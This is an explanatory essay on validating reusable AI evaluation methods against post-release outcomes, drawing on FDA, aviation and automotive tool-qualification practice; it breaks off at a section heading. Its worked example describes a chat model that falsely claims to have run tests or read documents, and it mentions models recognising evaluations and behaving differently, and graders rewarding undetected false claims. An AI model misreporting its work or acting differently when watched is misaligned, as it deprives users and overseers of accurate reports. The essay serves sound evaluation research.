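# Validating reusable AI evaluation methods against real-world outcomes

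## What it means to validate an evaluation method

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and outside researchers and government institutes run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Teams usually reuse an evaluation across models, with the same questions, simulated surroundings and pass mark. This reusable procedure is called an evaluation method, or pipeline. Validating the method means showing that its results predict what happens when people use the model outside testing.

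Validating an evaluation method means checking whether it can show that a model is acceptable. Running the method can, at best, show whether a particular model is acceptable. A low rate of bad behaviour on the test counts in the model's favour only if somebody has already shown that low rates on this test go with low rates in real use. Running the test again cannot show this. It requires comparing test results with observations made after release, preferably for several models, since a match for one model could be luck.

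### The parts of a pipeline

Suppose a travel company wants to use a language model as its customer chat assistant but fears that the assistant will promise refunds that company policy forbids. The outcome it cares about is the share of real conversations that contain such a promise. The inputs of its evaluation pipeline are 500 refund requests written by staff. The environment is a mock booking system plus a second language model that plays the customer. The prompting and tools are the instructions the assistant receives and the look-up functions it can call. The grader is a program that labels whether each transcript contains a forbidden promise. The score is the percentage of transcripts labeled as containing one, and the decision rule is to release the assistant if the score is under 1%.

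The grader finds forbidden promises in 4 of the 500 transcripts, or 0.8%, and the company goes ahead. Three months later auditors read a large sample of real chats and find forbidden promises in 5% of them. Any part of the pipeline could have caused the gap.

The inputs may leave out the hard cases. Staff may have written short, polite requests about single tickets, while real customers write about half-cancelled trips and family emergencies. Or the environment may be unrealistic. The simulated customer may accept the first refusal, while real customers argue for ten turns and the assistant gives in on the seventh. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a preprint on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), describes research that measured this problem. Researchers tested agents on retail tasks with simulated customers, and the agents' success rate varied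 by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real people in four countries, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

Differences in prompting and tools cause failures that are harder to notice. The company tested the assistant with a one-paragraph instruction, but marketing added a line about keeping customers happy just before launch, so the system that launched was not the one tested, even though the model was the same. The grader may also check only for the word "refund" and miss "we'll put the money back on your card", in which case 0.8% is only the rate of promises that use the word "refund".

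The score can mislead even when every label is right. Suppose all 4 failures were among the 20 test requests about group travel, so the failure rate was 20% for those requests and zero for the rest. Group travel makes up 4% of the test but 25% of real chats. The real failure rate is then 25% × 20% = 5%, as the auditors found, but the test average hid it because group travel was underrepresented.

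Finally, the decision rule can be wrong even if the measurement is perfect. The company chose its 1% limit when the chat handled 1,000 conversations a month, and staff could correct ten bad promises by telephone. At 200,000 conversations a month, the same limit allows 2,000 bad promises. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that thresholds in general have to fit the setting and the consequences of a wrong classification.

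Real pipelines have faults as crude as these. Caban cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with scoring rules. The reviewers found flawed tasks in seven benchmarks and flawed judging of results in seven. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks.

How such faults add up is less clear. Caban proposes that they multiply. He divides a pipeline into task generation, simulated users and judging, gives each a validity between 0 and 1, and writes

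V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

so that losses of 30%, 20% and 25% leave at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of the valid signal. He offers this as a heuristic and not as a theorem, and it assumes that the faults are independent. They can also cancel. If the travel company's inputs are too easy and its grader is too strict, the final percentage may land near the truth for one assistant and miss badly for the next. Inspecting the parts is therefore a good way to find faults, but only a comparison of the final result with the outcome shows what they amount to together.

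### Reliability and the kinds of validity

*MindShift* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to language models, defines reliability as the consistency of responses and distinguishes it from validity, which concerns whether the test measures what it should. An evaluation method is reliable if a second run on the same model, or a second grader on the same transcripts, gives much the same result.

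For graders the usual measure is inter-rater reliability, the degree to which raters agree, and raw agreement is a poor guide to it when the behaviour is rare. Two graders who each label 1% of transcripts at random will agree on about 98% of them (0.99² + 0.01²) without having read a word. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

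The random graders get a kappa of about 0, and graders who always agree get 1. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found no chance-corrected statistic in 26 of them. He picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

Validity is a larger family. Salaudeen and colleagues take their general definition from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing: validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under that heading they separate several kinds, which look like this for the travel assistant, with reliability added for contrast:

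| Property | Question | What it would mean for the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does repetition give the same result? | A second run also comes out near 0.8% |
| Content validity | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | The 500 requests include group bookings and half-cancelled trips |
| Construct validity | Does the test measure the intended abstract quality? | The score reflects adherence to policy, not avoidance of one word |
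| Criterion validity | Does the result correlate with a validated standard or an observed outcome? | Scores agree with expert auditors' ratings |
| Predictive validity (a form of criterion validity) | Does the result predict later outcomes? | Assistants with higher scores go on to make more forbidden promises |
| External validity | Do results hold in other settings? | The rate stays about the same with real customers and in other languages |

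A tester may want to make a claim about a *criterion* or a *construct*. A criterion is something one can observe directly, such as the share of chats with a forbidden promise. A construct is abstract, such as "trustworthiness" or "mathematical reasoning", and one can only measure it through indicators. Besides predictive validity, the other form of criterion validity is concurrent validity, which is agreement with a validated assessment made at the same time and under the same conditions. Concurrent evidence is much easier to collect than predictive evidence because the tester doesn't have to wait for a later outcome.

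Salaudeen and colleagues examine GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers often cite as a sign of reasoning ability. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but weak evidence that it can answer scientific questions in general. For the broader claim, they find some concurrent evidence, because the accuracy of human experts on the test provides an outside standard for comparison. They find no predictive evidence, because nobody had checked scores against later performance on specialised assessments, though they considered only the evidence in the original GPQA paper and later work could have filled the gap. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Strictly, "validating a method" is shorthand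 for validating a step from its results to a conclusion within some context of use, meaning the systems, setting and decision for which people may rely on those results.

Denny Borsboom and co-authors disagree. They hold that validity belongs to the test itself, so a test is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure, however people use the scores. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen lean the other way, holding that a test can be valid for a particular use if it reliably predicts what its users care about, even if theorists disagree about what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues also emphasize use. That seems right for a release decision, since the travel company needs to know how many bad promises to expect and doesn't need a theory of obedience to policy. But a reused method will eventually be applied to new kinds of model, and an unexplained correlation gives little reason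 to expect the same prediction to hold for them.

An evaluation method can easily be reliable without having predictive validity. The keyword grader is perfectly reliable because it is a fixed program that labels the same transcript the same way every time. If the company uses it to compare two assistants, though, it can end up preferring the worse one. Suppose one assistant says "refund" whenever it makes a forbidden promise, scores 0.8%, and makes such promises in 1% of real chats. The other usually says "money back", so it scores only 0.1% even though it makes forbidden promises in 6% of real chats. The company will prefer the second assistant, and repeating the grading won't change the result.

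Something similar has happened with real models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave language models tests of sexism, racism and moral attitudes that psychologists had written for people, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The test scores related to one another much as theory predicts, but their correlations with behaviour were negative or weakly positive. On sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst in the tasks tended to get the lowest scores for those attitudes, so anyone choosing a model by its scores would have chosen badly. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) lists several earlier studies that reported reliable results from personality and values questionnaires given to language models. These are different questionnaires, so the two papers together do not clearly show that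 any one test is reliable but fails to predict behaviour. The second paper also cautions that the behavioural tasks researchers compare questionnaires against often lack independent validation themselves. A weak correlation can therefore result from a flawed task, and a laboratory task still differs from use after release.

### External validity in the EU Code of Practice

External validity has also entered European regulation through the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Providers can use the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Independent experts drafted it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body set up under the Act, have confirmed that it is adequate for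 showing compliance. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with evaluations. That chapter concerns only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", and its chairs say on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they wrote it with about 5 to 15 providers in mind.

Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of legal compliance, and providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

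Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, reproducibility and external validity. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as science allows within the test setting and free of methodological faults that could undermine them. Reproducibility, which is close to reliability, means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. External validity means that evaluations are "suitably calibrated", so that results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".

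This definition is demanding, because "calibrated" ordinarily implies that somebody has checked the proxy against the thing it stands in for. The Code's examples of how a provider might demonstrate external validity are much weaker: documenting the test environment, how it diverges from the real-world context, and how diverse it is. These all describe the test, and none compares a result with a real-world outcome. The travel company could accurately document that its simulated customers give up sooner than real ones and still not know whether the real rate of forbidden promises was 1% or 5%.

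The list of examples is open-ended, so a provider could offer a comparison with outcomes as proof. Signatories also commit to monitoring after release, which could supply some of the data. Describing the environment is useful too, because it shows where to look for a gap, but it cannot show how large the gap is.

### Why reuse raises the stakes

A fault in a one-off test spoils one decision, but if the travel company runs its pipeline on twelve assistants, the keyword grader can distort all twelve results. Averaging the results will not remove these errors, because they share a cause. The scores may even look reassuringly consistent across assistants.

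Public benchmarks spread the same problem across organisations. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) point out that researchers, engineers, buyers, operators and regulators all rely on them for different purposes, until some become standards by default. One of their examples is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language scored by a single automated service. It has become an accepted measure of toxicity and a component of larger test suites, and the service's known biases have carried over with it. Their paper mainly argues about power in AI research, but it also cites a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, slightly under half of which had no reported construct validation. The review counted a written rationale as validation, so the share of benchmarks checked against real-world outcomes is presumably smaller than the share it counted as validated.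 Legal duties can also depend on benchmark scores. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

Reuse also has an advantage, because the effort of validating a method properly is spread over every later decision. The most direct evidence comes from running the method on a model, recording the result, releasing the model, and comparing the result with what happens. This evidence comes too late for the decision to release that model. For a new model, people therefore argue from transfer or similarity. In a transfer argument, a method that predicted well for earlier systems is expected to predict well for this one. In a similarity argument, the new model should be no riskier than a reference model that somebody has already assessed, because it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference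 that matters. The Code of Practice contains a version of this similarity test. Both arguments can be ready before release, but transfer depends on outcome comparisons for the earlier systems, and similarity depends on the reference model's own assessment having been right.

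## Defining what the method is for and qualifying it for that use

A transfer or similarity argument relies on earlier comparisons that covered only certain models, tasks and users. A context of use is a written statement of those limits, ideally made before anyone collects data. Qualification is a documented judgement that the method is good enough within those limits. Medicine, aviation and car-making have established procedures for this, and parts of them suit AI evaluation well.

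### Writing a context of use

The first step is to define the question the method has to answer. In the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan advises that, for simulations of medical devices, this question should be about the real world and as precise as possible. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected loading is specific enough to test.

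In AI, for example, a chat model that works with files and code sometimes gives the user a false account of what it did. It writes that it ran the tests when it ran none, or that it read a whole contract after opening the first 12 of 80 pages. A usable question is what share of the model's replies will claim work that it did not do, since "Is the model honest?" is too broad here.

Suppose the developer builds a pipeline to answer this before each release. The pipeline takes 40,000 recorded requests from users who agreed to this use, runs the new model on them with working copies of its tools, and logs every tool call. A second language model, the grader, compares each reply with the log and labels false claims. The score is the share of replies that contain at least one false claim.

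The context of use has to specify which models the method works for, because results from models that answer within seconds are weak evidence about models that work alone for a day. It also has to state the access level, meaning what the evaluator can see and control. This grader needs the tool logs, so an outside tester who sees only the replies cannot run the method. The context of use should also describe the tools and users, because they determine which false claims are possible and how often the model has occasion to make one. The behaviour needs a definition that two readers would apply in the same way. For example, the definition should settle whether "I checked the figures" is false if the model reread the figures but recalculated nothing.

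The last two elements, the decision and the error it can bear, depend on each other. Suppose the developer can accept false claims in at most 1 reply in 500, or 0.2%, and the pipeline's forecasts are reliable to within a factor of two. A forecast of 0.1% could then mean a real rate of 0.2%, so 0.1% is the highest forecast on which the developer can safely release. In general,

release limit = acceptable rate / largest expected multiplicative error

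With a fivefold error, the limit falls to 0.04%. A method that crude is still useful if new models typically score 0.02%. But a method with a twofold error cannot show whether a model that scores 0.15% is acceptable, because the model's real rate could be anywhere from 0.075% to 0.3%. Whether a method is accurate enough therefore depends on how close models' scores are to the limit.

Written out in full, the context of use might read:

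> This pipeline estimates the share of replies in which a chat model claims work that it did not do. It applies to our general-purpose text models when they finish a request within ten minutes and thirty tool calls. The evaluator has full developer access: the exact model, system prompt and sampling settings that users will get, and complete logs of tool calls. The tools are file reading, web search and an isolated environment for running code. The users are adults who write in English in our own app, for office work and programming. The pipeline does not cover companies that build their own products on the model. A reply counts as a misstatement if it says or clearly implies that the model ran, read, checked or changed something, and the log shows that it did not. "I checked" requires at least one logged action that could have revealed an error. Wrong answers and promises of future work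 do not count. We use the result only to decide whether to release the model without an automatic check of its claims against the logs. It is the main evidence, alongside a staff reading of 500 test replies. We accept a real rate of up to 0.2% over the first 90 days. The forecast may be wrong by a factor of two either way, so we release without the check only if the forecast is 0.1% or lower. Nobody may use the result for a model that we trained on the pipeline's requests or labels.

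The developer excluded those cases because it has no data on them yet. FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process* describes a context of use as the boundary within which the available data justify using a tool. It encourages applicants to be "judicious in scope" at first and to widen the context as more studies come in. The chat developer could add Spanish once it has compared forecasts with outcomes for Spanish-speaking users.

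### How the FDA qualifies drug development tools

Drug makers use blood markers, symptom questionnaires and animal models of disease to judge drugs, much as AI developers use evaluations to judge AI systems. A bad tool can distort the results of every trial that relies on it. Since 2016, the U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools* has set out a formal process for qualifying such tools. It defines qualification as a determination that a tool and its proposed context of use "can be relied upon to have a specific interpretation and application" in developing and reviewing drugs.

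*Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (FDA, 2020) describes three stages that an applicant goes through. A short letter of intent describes the tool, the need for it, the context of use and the scientific rationale. A qualification plan sets out the existing data, the gaps in them, and how the applicant will collect and analyse the rest. The full qualification package contains the finished studies, with protocols, analysis plans, program files and normally the data on individual subjects. The FDA aims to review these in 3, 6 and 10 months respectively. If it turns down a letter or plan, the applicant cannot move to the next stage until the FDA accepts a revised one.

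Once the FDA has qualified a tool, anyone may use it within its context of use to support the approval of any drug. The FDA generally does not need to reconsider whether the tool is suitable, according to its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Programs*. This works because the FDA judges the tool for a specific context of use, and neither changes from one drug to the next. Reviewers of each drug can concentrate on whether its maker stayed within that context and on what the results show. Under the U.S. Code, qualifying a tool does not change the standard of evidence for approving drugs, so a company still has to prove that its drug works.

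Qualification is voluntary, and reviewers can accept an unqualified tool for a single application if the science supports it. The FDA may withdraw or modify a qualification when new information undermines its basis, and it must publish such decisions along with the submissions and summary reviews.

In medicine, the closest equivalent to an AI evaluation is the surrogate endpoint, a measure such as a laboratory value that stands in for a benefit to patients. Under the statute, a surrogate known to predict clinical benefit can support ordinary approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval. An AI developer could adopt the same distinction. A pipeline that had forecast well for several models might justify a general release, while one with a plausible rationale and a single successful forecast might justify only a limited release.

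For the chat pipeline, the letter of intent would consist of the context of use above and a page of reasons. The plan would name the released models to compare, the outcome to measure and the way to calculate error, all before anyone looked at the results. The package would contain the forecasts, outcomes, transcripts and code. Once the pipeline had qualified, the team behind the next chat model could run it and discuss only that model's score and whether the model fell within the context of use. The weak point is the reviewer, because an AI developer that followed this procedure alone would be both applicant and judge, whereas a drug company cannot qualify its own tool. Using a separate team as the reviewer would help somewhat, and using an outside body would help more.

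### How much evidence is enough

The FDA's 2020 guidance describes the procedure but deliberately leaves out evidentiary standards. V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for medical device simulations (*Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*, 2018), offers a way to set them. Under V&V 40, the credibility a simulation needs depends on how heavily a decision relies on it and on the consequences if that decision is wrong.

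V&V 40 combines these two considerations into "model risk", the possibility that the simulation (the "model") leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. One component is influence, the weight of the simulation's results relative to other evidence. The other is decision consequence, which does not depend on the simulation's quality. Pathmanathan explained in the FDA webinar that assessors should assume the answer to the question is wrong, then consider how likely the patient is to be harmed and how severely.

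The same simulation can therefore need different amounts of evidence. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies V&V 40 to metal plates for broken ribs in two contexts. In one, the simulation is the only evidence that a changed design performs well enough. In the other, the simulation has less influence because engineers base the decision mainly on tests of physical plates.

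Risk then determines how rigorous each part of the validation should be. In laboratory tests, for example, the number of samples can range from one to several to a statistically meaningful number, and a medium risk can justify several. No formula combines these levels of rigor into a total. ASME says the standard is not a quantitative method, and the FDA's Brent Craven acknowledged in the webinar that the justification is "somewhat subjective sometimes". The agency therefore recommends that manufacturers justify the plan before the studies and the results afterwards. Committing to a standard of evidence in advance makes it harder for a developer to lower it once the results are in.

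The chat pipeline's influence is high because it supplies the main evidence for the release decision. Its influence would be lower if the developer first released the model to 1% of users and had auditors read replies for two weeks. The consequence depends on the work. A false claim that tests passed can put broken code into a payment system, whereas a false claim to have checked spelling wastes a few minutes. If the pipeline supplements a trial release for office work, successful forecasts for one or two earlier models may be enough. If the decision rests on the pipeline alone and users write payment software, the developer should want many more comparisons. Some should involve models that turned out to misstate their work often, because testing the method only on well-behaved models doesn't show that it can detect a bad one.

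V&V 40 also separates three activities that AI teams can confuse. Verification checks whether the software does the intended calculation, and it needs no real-world data. Calibration adjusts the simulation to fit observations. Validation compares the simulation with observations that nobody used to build it. If the chat developer rewrites the grader's instructions until the score matches the observed rate for last year's model, that is calibration, and only testing the forecast for a different model can count as validation.

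### Tool qualification in aviation and road vehicles

Aircraft software engineers face a related problem with tools such as code generators and checkers. The aviation standard DO-178C calls for qualification when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Its companion, DO-330, describes what qualification involves. Qualification has five levels, assigned according to what a fault in the tool could do and how critical the aircraft software is.

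A code generator faces the strictest requirements because its output runs on the aircraft, so a fault in the generator can introduce an error there. For the most critical software, it has to meet level 1. A checking tool can only miss an error that already exists, so it normally has to meet level 5, the least strict. This rises to level 4 for the two most critical classes of software if the team also uses the tool's clean result to justify skipping other work, such as a separate review.

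Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a team first determines whether a tool's malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, the team rates its confidence that someone or something else would prevent or catch the malfunction. A tool needs no qualification if it could do neither kind of damage or if the team would very probably catch its faults. Low confidence in detection puts a tool in the most demanding of three classes. The team then has to build confidence in the tool, for instance by validating it or by assessing how its makers developed it.

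The chat pipeline looks like a checking tool, because it adds nothing to the model but can miss false claims. If a low score leads the developer to cancel the staff reading of 500 replies, the pipeline becomes more like the aviation tools at level 4. If the developer uses the grader's labels to train the next model, the pipeline starts to resemble a code generator. A grader that misses a certain kind of false claim would then reward the model for making it, which would put the fault into the product. A team should therefore qualify a grader separately for training and for evaluation, even when the program is the same.

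Detection is the harder question because users often cannot see the logs, so someone who reads "all tests passed" may never discover that no test ran. User complaints are therefore an unreliable way to catch this behaviour, and without auditors the pipeline would belong in the most demanding ISO class. A pipeline that estimates how often a model uses rude language would need less qualification, since users notice rudeness at once.

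### Which changes void a qualification

Evaluation pipelines change constantly, and repeating the whole validation after every edit would make reuse pointless. FDA guidance suggests how much to repeat after different kinds of change. An original applicant who modifies a qualified tool without changing its context of use returns to the second stage and submits a new qualification plan. If the context of use changes, the applicant starts again with a letter of intent. Qualifying a biomarker, a biological characteristic that serves as an indicator, does not tie it to one measurement technique. A drug maker may use another technique after showing that it performs the same or similarly.

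The following table applies these principles to the chat pipeline. The placements are judgements for this example, and a team supporting a riskier decision should be stricter.

| What changes | Qualification stands | Partial check | Qualification void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Same grader model and instructions, new hardware | New grader model or reworded instructions: regrade stored replies from earlier models and recalculate the forecast errors | New definition of a misstatement |
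| Prompt | Corrected typing error in a file the model never sees | Revised system prompt, matching the product: run old and new versions on the same requests | Staff-written requests in place of recorded ones |
| Tool access | Faster search with identical results | New version of a tool already in the context of use | New kind of tool, such as sending email, or tasks that last for hours |
| Sampling settings | New random seed | New temperature (which controls how varied the output is) or length limit, in both test and product | Test settings that differ from what users get |
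| Use of the result | New team, same decision | More users of the same kind: recalculate the acceptable rate | New decision, new user group or smaller tolerated error |

"Void" means the earlier evidence alone no longer justifies the result. The method may still work, but whether it works outside its qualified range is a question of transfer.

The partial check for a new grader takes little work if the developer has kept its old transcripts. Suppose it has replies from five earlier models whose real rates it knows from human auditors. It can regrade those replies, recalculate the five forecasts and see whether each is still within a factor of two of the real rate, without waiting for new outcomes. However, a better grader can fail this check. If the old grader missed half of the false claims, but the recorded requests were unusually difficult and produced twice as many as normal use, the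 two errors cancelled and the forecasts were accurate. A grader that misses nothing would double every forecast, leaving no room for any other error.

Some changes happen without the developer's knowledge. For example, a company may rent its grader from a provider that updates the model without changing its name. ISO 26262 calls for teams to record the version and configuration of each tool, and AI teams should do the same. They can also regrade a fixed set of labelled transcripts before every run, which would expose most unannounced updates. Periodic checks are still necessary to catch changes that nobody notices.

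### Where the comparison fails

All of these precedents depend on the thing under test being fairly stable. Engineers can check a compiler against the written definition of its programming language. A blood marker has no such specification, but human biology changes little between drug trials. Each new chat model that an AI evaluation tests, however, may have a different design, different training and abilities that no earlier model had, and no specification lists the ways it might misstate its work.

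The FDA wrote the V&V 40 guidance for simulations based on physics or other known mechanisms, and the guidance excludes standalone machine learning. The laws of mechanics give engineers a reason to expect a simulation validated for one metal implant to work for a slightly different shape. Evaluation developers usually have no such reason, only a record of past forecasts.

Unlike an implant in a test rig, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This evaluation awareness could make the pipeline's forecasts wrong even when no part of the pipeline has changed. Developers can cause a similar problem by training a model until it passes. The clause about training in the example context of use guards against this but does little about evaluation awareness.

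The procedure is also slow. The FDA's three review targets add up to 19 months, not including the studies, and a chat pipeline could be used on several generations of models in that time. AI developers would need a shorter procedure, probably with narrower contexts of use and more frequent checks.

Aviation also doesn't rely on any single tool to show that an aircraft is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which discusses safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test flights succeed. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on tests around the time of release. They reject the idea that AI is too novel for older methods to be relevant,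 and they want developers to gather evidence from design through to retirement. If they are right about current practice, AI evaluations influence decisions more than engineering tools usually do, and by the logic of V&V 40 they need stronger validation.

### What reporting proposals ask for

The record of a qualification should include details such as the grader's version and the sampling settings, because without them nobody can tell whether the pipeline has changed since it was qualified. Several groups have proposed standard records for AI evaluations, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose one of the broadest in *Evaluation Cards*. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed practitioners and compared their format with fifteen earlier reporting formats and tools. They found that none of the fifteen combined a reporting framework, data on individual runs and descriptions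 of benchmarks in one record.

Their framework follows an evaluation through five stages:

- **Design:** the goals, what the test measures and in what context, evidence of validity, and any plans registered in advance.
- **Before execution:** the protocol, how the evaluators validated the scoring, pilot runs, and precautions against leaked test items, gaming and evaluation awareness.
- **Execution:** logs of each run, and any adaptations or differences between runs.
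- **Lifecycle:** access to the data, later use and maintenance.
- **Reporting and publication:** how others can replicate the work, and what the evaluators disclose about their process.

A developer could record most of the chat pipeline's context of use under these headings, but the framework doesn't require evaluators to complete every field. Like the Code of Practice's examples, the headings don't specifically include comparing results with outcomes after release, though such a comparison would fit under validity.

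Current reports give much less detail than the proposal calls for. Reuel and colleagues applied their format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. These settings include the temperature, the length limit and the prompt template, and the table above calls for a partial check when any of those three changes. Where a developer and an outside party had reported on the same thing, the developers had supplied none of these settings and the outside parties 16.6%. When several organisations had published the same measurement, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in setup may explain some of these disagreements, but it is hard to tell without the missing settings.

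*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for more detail than settings. Wherever law and ethics allow, evaluators would publish each test item, the test conditions, the model's response and the score for that item. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The archive stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received, so readers can see when somebody changed the prompt. A team also needs records like these to regrade old replies with a new grader. Developers may train on published items, deliberately or not, but the paper considers that risk manageable. For the chat pipeline, privacy is probably the greater obstacle, since its test items are real people's requests. The developer could keep the full record private, let an outside reviewer inspect it under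 confidentiality, and publish the settings and error figures.

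## Choosing the real-world outcome and collecting enough of it

Qualifying a method requires real-world outcomes to compare with its forecasts. In the chat developer's context of use, the outcome is the share of real replies in the first 90 days that claim work the model did not do. To observe that share, the developer could grade a sample of real conversations, count complaints, search incident records, run a field trial, or have experts inspect the work that users finally produced. These sources can give quite different impressions of the same model because they measure different things and miss different cases.

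### Where outcomes come from

| Outcome | What it captures | When it arrives | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded production traffic | How often a defined behaviour occurs in real use | Days to weeks after release | Leaves out conversations the developer may not read, and repeats the grader's errors |
| User reports | Problems that users notice and care about | Hours to months | Misses what users cannot see, and rises and falls with publicity |
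| Incident records | Serious harm, often with detail about its causes | Months or years | Favours dramatic cases that someone traced to the AI system |
| Field trials | The difference the system makes to people's work, compared with people who lack it | Months, perhaps after a newer model has come out | Volunteers and trial sites may be unusual |
| Expert review of finished work | Whether the result was any good, including faults nobody reported | Weeks to months | Covers only work that people finished and kept |

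Graded traffic suits the chat developer best, because its question is about replies. But a developer can rarely grade all of its traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with real ChatGPT conversations. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, the coding product, outside software built on the model, and every conversation with an attached file. With the same exclusions, the chat developer would never see its model claim to have read an 80-page contract a user had attached.

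The time window matters too. Williams and colleagues counted outcomes from day 7 to day 21 after release, which gives an answer quickly. But in earlier releases, the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts during those periods, so changes in use may not explain all of the variation. The chat developer's limit covers 90 days, so it should spread its sample over all of them.

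User reports have no reliable denominator. If complaints about invented test results rise from ten in May to twenty in June, the model may have got worse, the number of users may have doubled, or a newspaper article may have prompted more people to look for them. Reports are still useful for discovering problems that nobody has defined yet, which a grader would not label.

Field trials and expert review get closer to the actual harm or benefit. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that most evaluations describe a model's output when they should measure what using the model does for people. It defines a system's utility as a person's capability after using it minus their capability before. The baseline can be what the person could do earlier or what they could do now without help. The choice matters because an assistant may help a junior programmer finish this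 week's work faster than she could alone, yet leave her less able to find bugs by herself in six months. Grading the assistant's replies would not detect that loss. That loss is outside the chat pipeline's context of use, but a developer that claimed its model makes people better programmers would have to measure it.

### Four ways to misread an outcome

A forecast can match the outcome simply because the same grader labelled both. Suppose the chat grader misses three-quarters of false claims, and the new model makes a false claim in 0.4% of replies, both in the test and in real use. The pipeline forecasts 0.1%, which is below the accepted 0.2%, so the developer releases the model. The grader then finds 0.1% in production, and the forecast looks perfect even though the real rate is twice the accepted one.

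False alarms cause a similar problem. If the grader wrongly flags 1 honest reply in 1,000, every model scores at least about 0.1%, so models with real rates of 0.01% and 0.03% look almost identical. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes the same effect in drug safety, where random errors that are equally common in all groups tend to shrink the apparent differences between them.

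Williams and colleagues used the same graders on simulated and real conversations, because changing the grader between test and production could shift the rate by itself. They say that their rates refer to what those graders report. As a second check, human auditors with access to the tool logs can read a random sample of production replies, including replies that the grader passed. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a hospital system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in use, and nobody could have counted those misses from the system's own alerts.

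Safeguards can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose the pipeline forecasts false claims in 0.3% of replies, so the developer releases the model with an automatic check that compares claims with the logs. Users then see false claims in only 0.03% of replies. The forecast seems ten times too high, though it may have been right about the model without the check. The developer should either test the model together with its safeguards or count the false claims that the check caught in production along with those that reached users. The same problem arises if the developer retrains the model before release in response to an alarming forecast, because the forecast then applies to a model that nobody will use.

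Some models produce no real-world outcome because they fail the tests and are never released. If the pipeline forecasts false claims in 0.5% of a new model's replies, the chat developer may well be right to shelve the model, but it then cannot check the forecast against public use. If the developer releases only models with forecasts of 0.1% or lower, it can discover that the pipeline wrongly passed a model but not that it wrongly rejected one. The released models also have similar forecasts, which makes it hard to see whether higher forecasts go with higher real rates of false claims.

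The developer can fill part of this gap by running the pipeline on models it released before the pipeline existed, since the pipeline's results did not determine which of them reached users. For a rejected model, a closely supervised release to staff could provide some evidence if the possible harm is mild, although staff differ from customers. If the feared harm is severe, the developer should accept that it will never observe the outcome.

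Finally, closer monitoring finds more incidents. Patients whom doctors test more often, for example, appear to have more side effects, which Hammad and colleagues call detection or surveillance bias. If the chat developer doubles its auditing team after bad press, recorded false claims may double even though the model hasn't changed. Too little monitoring is more dangerous, because a product that nobody monitors appears to cause no harm. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they followed, and for how long. The chat developer can protect its comparison by auditing a random sample of fixed size in the same way every month and reporting separately whatever extra monitoring finds.

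### How many cases to collect

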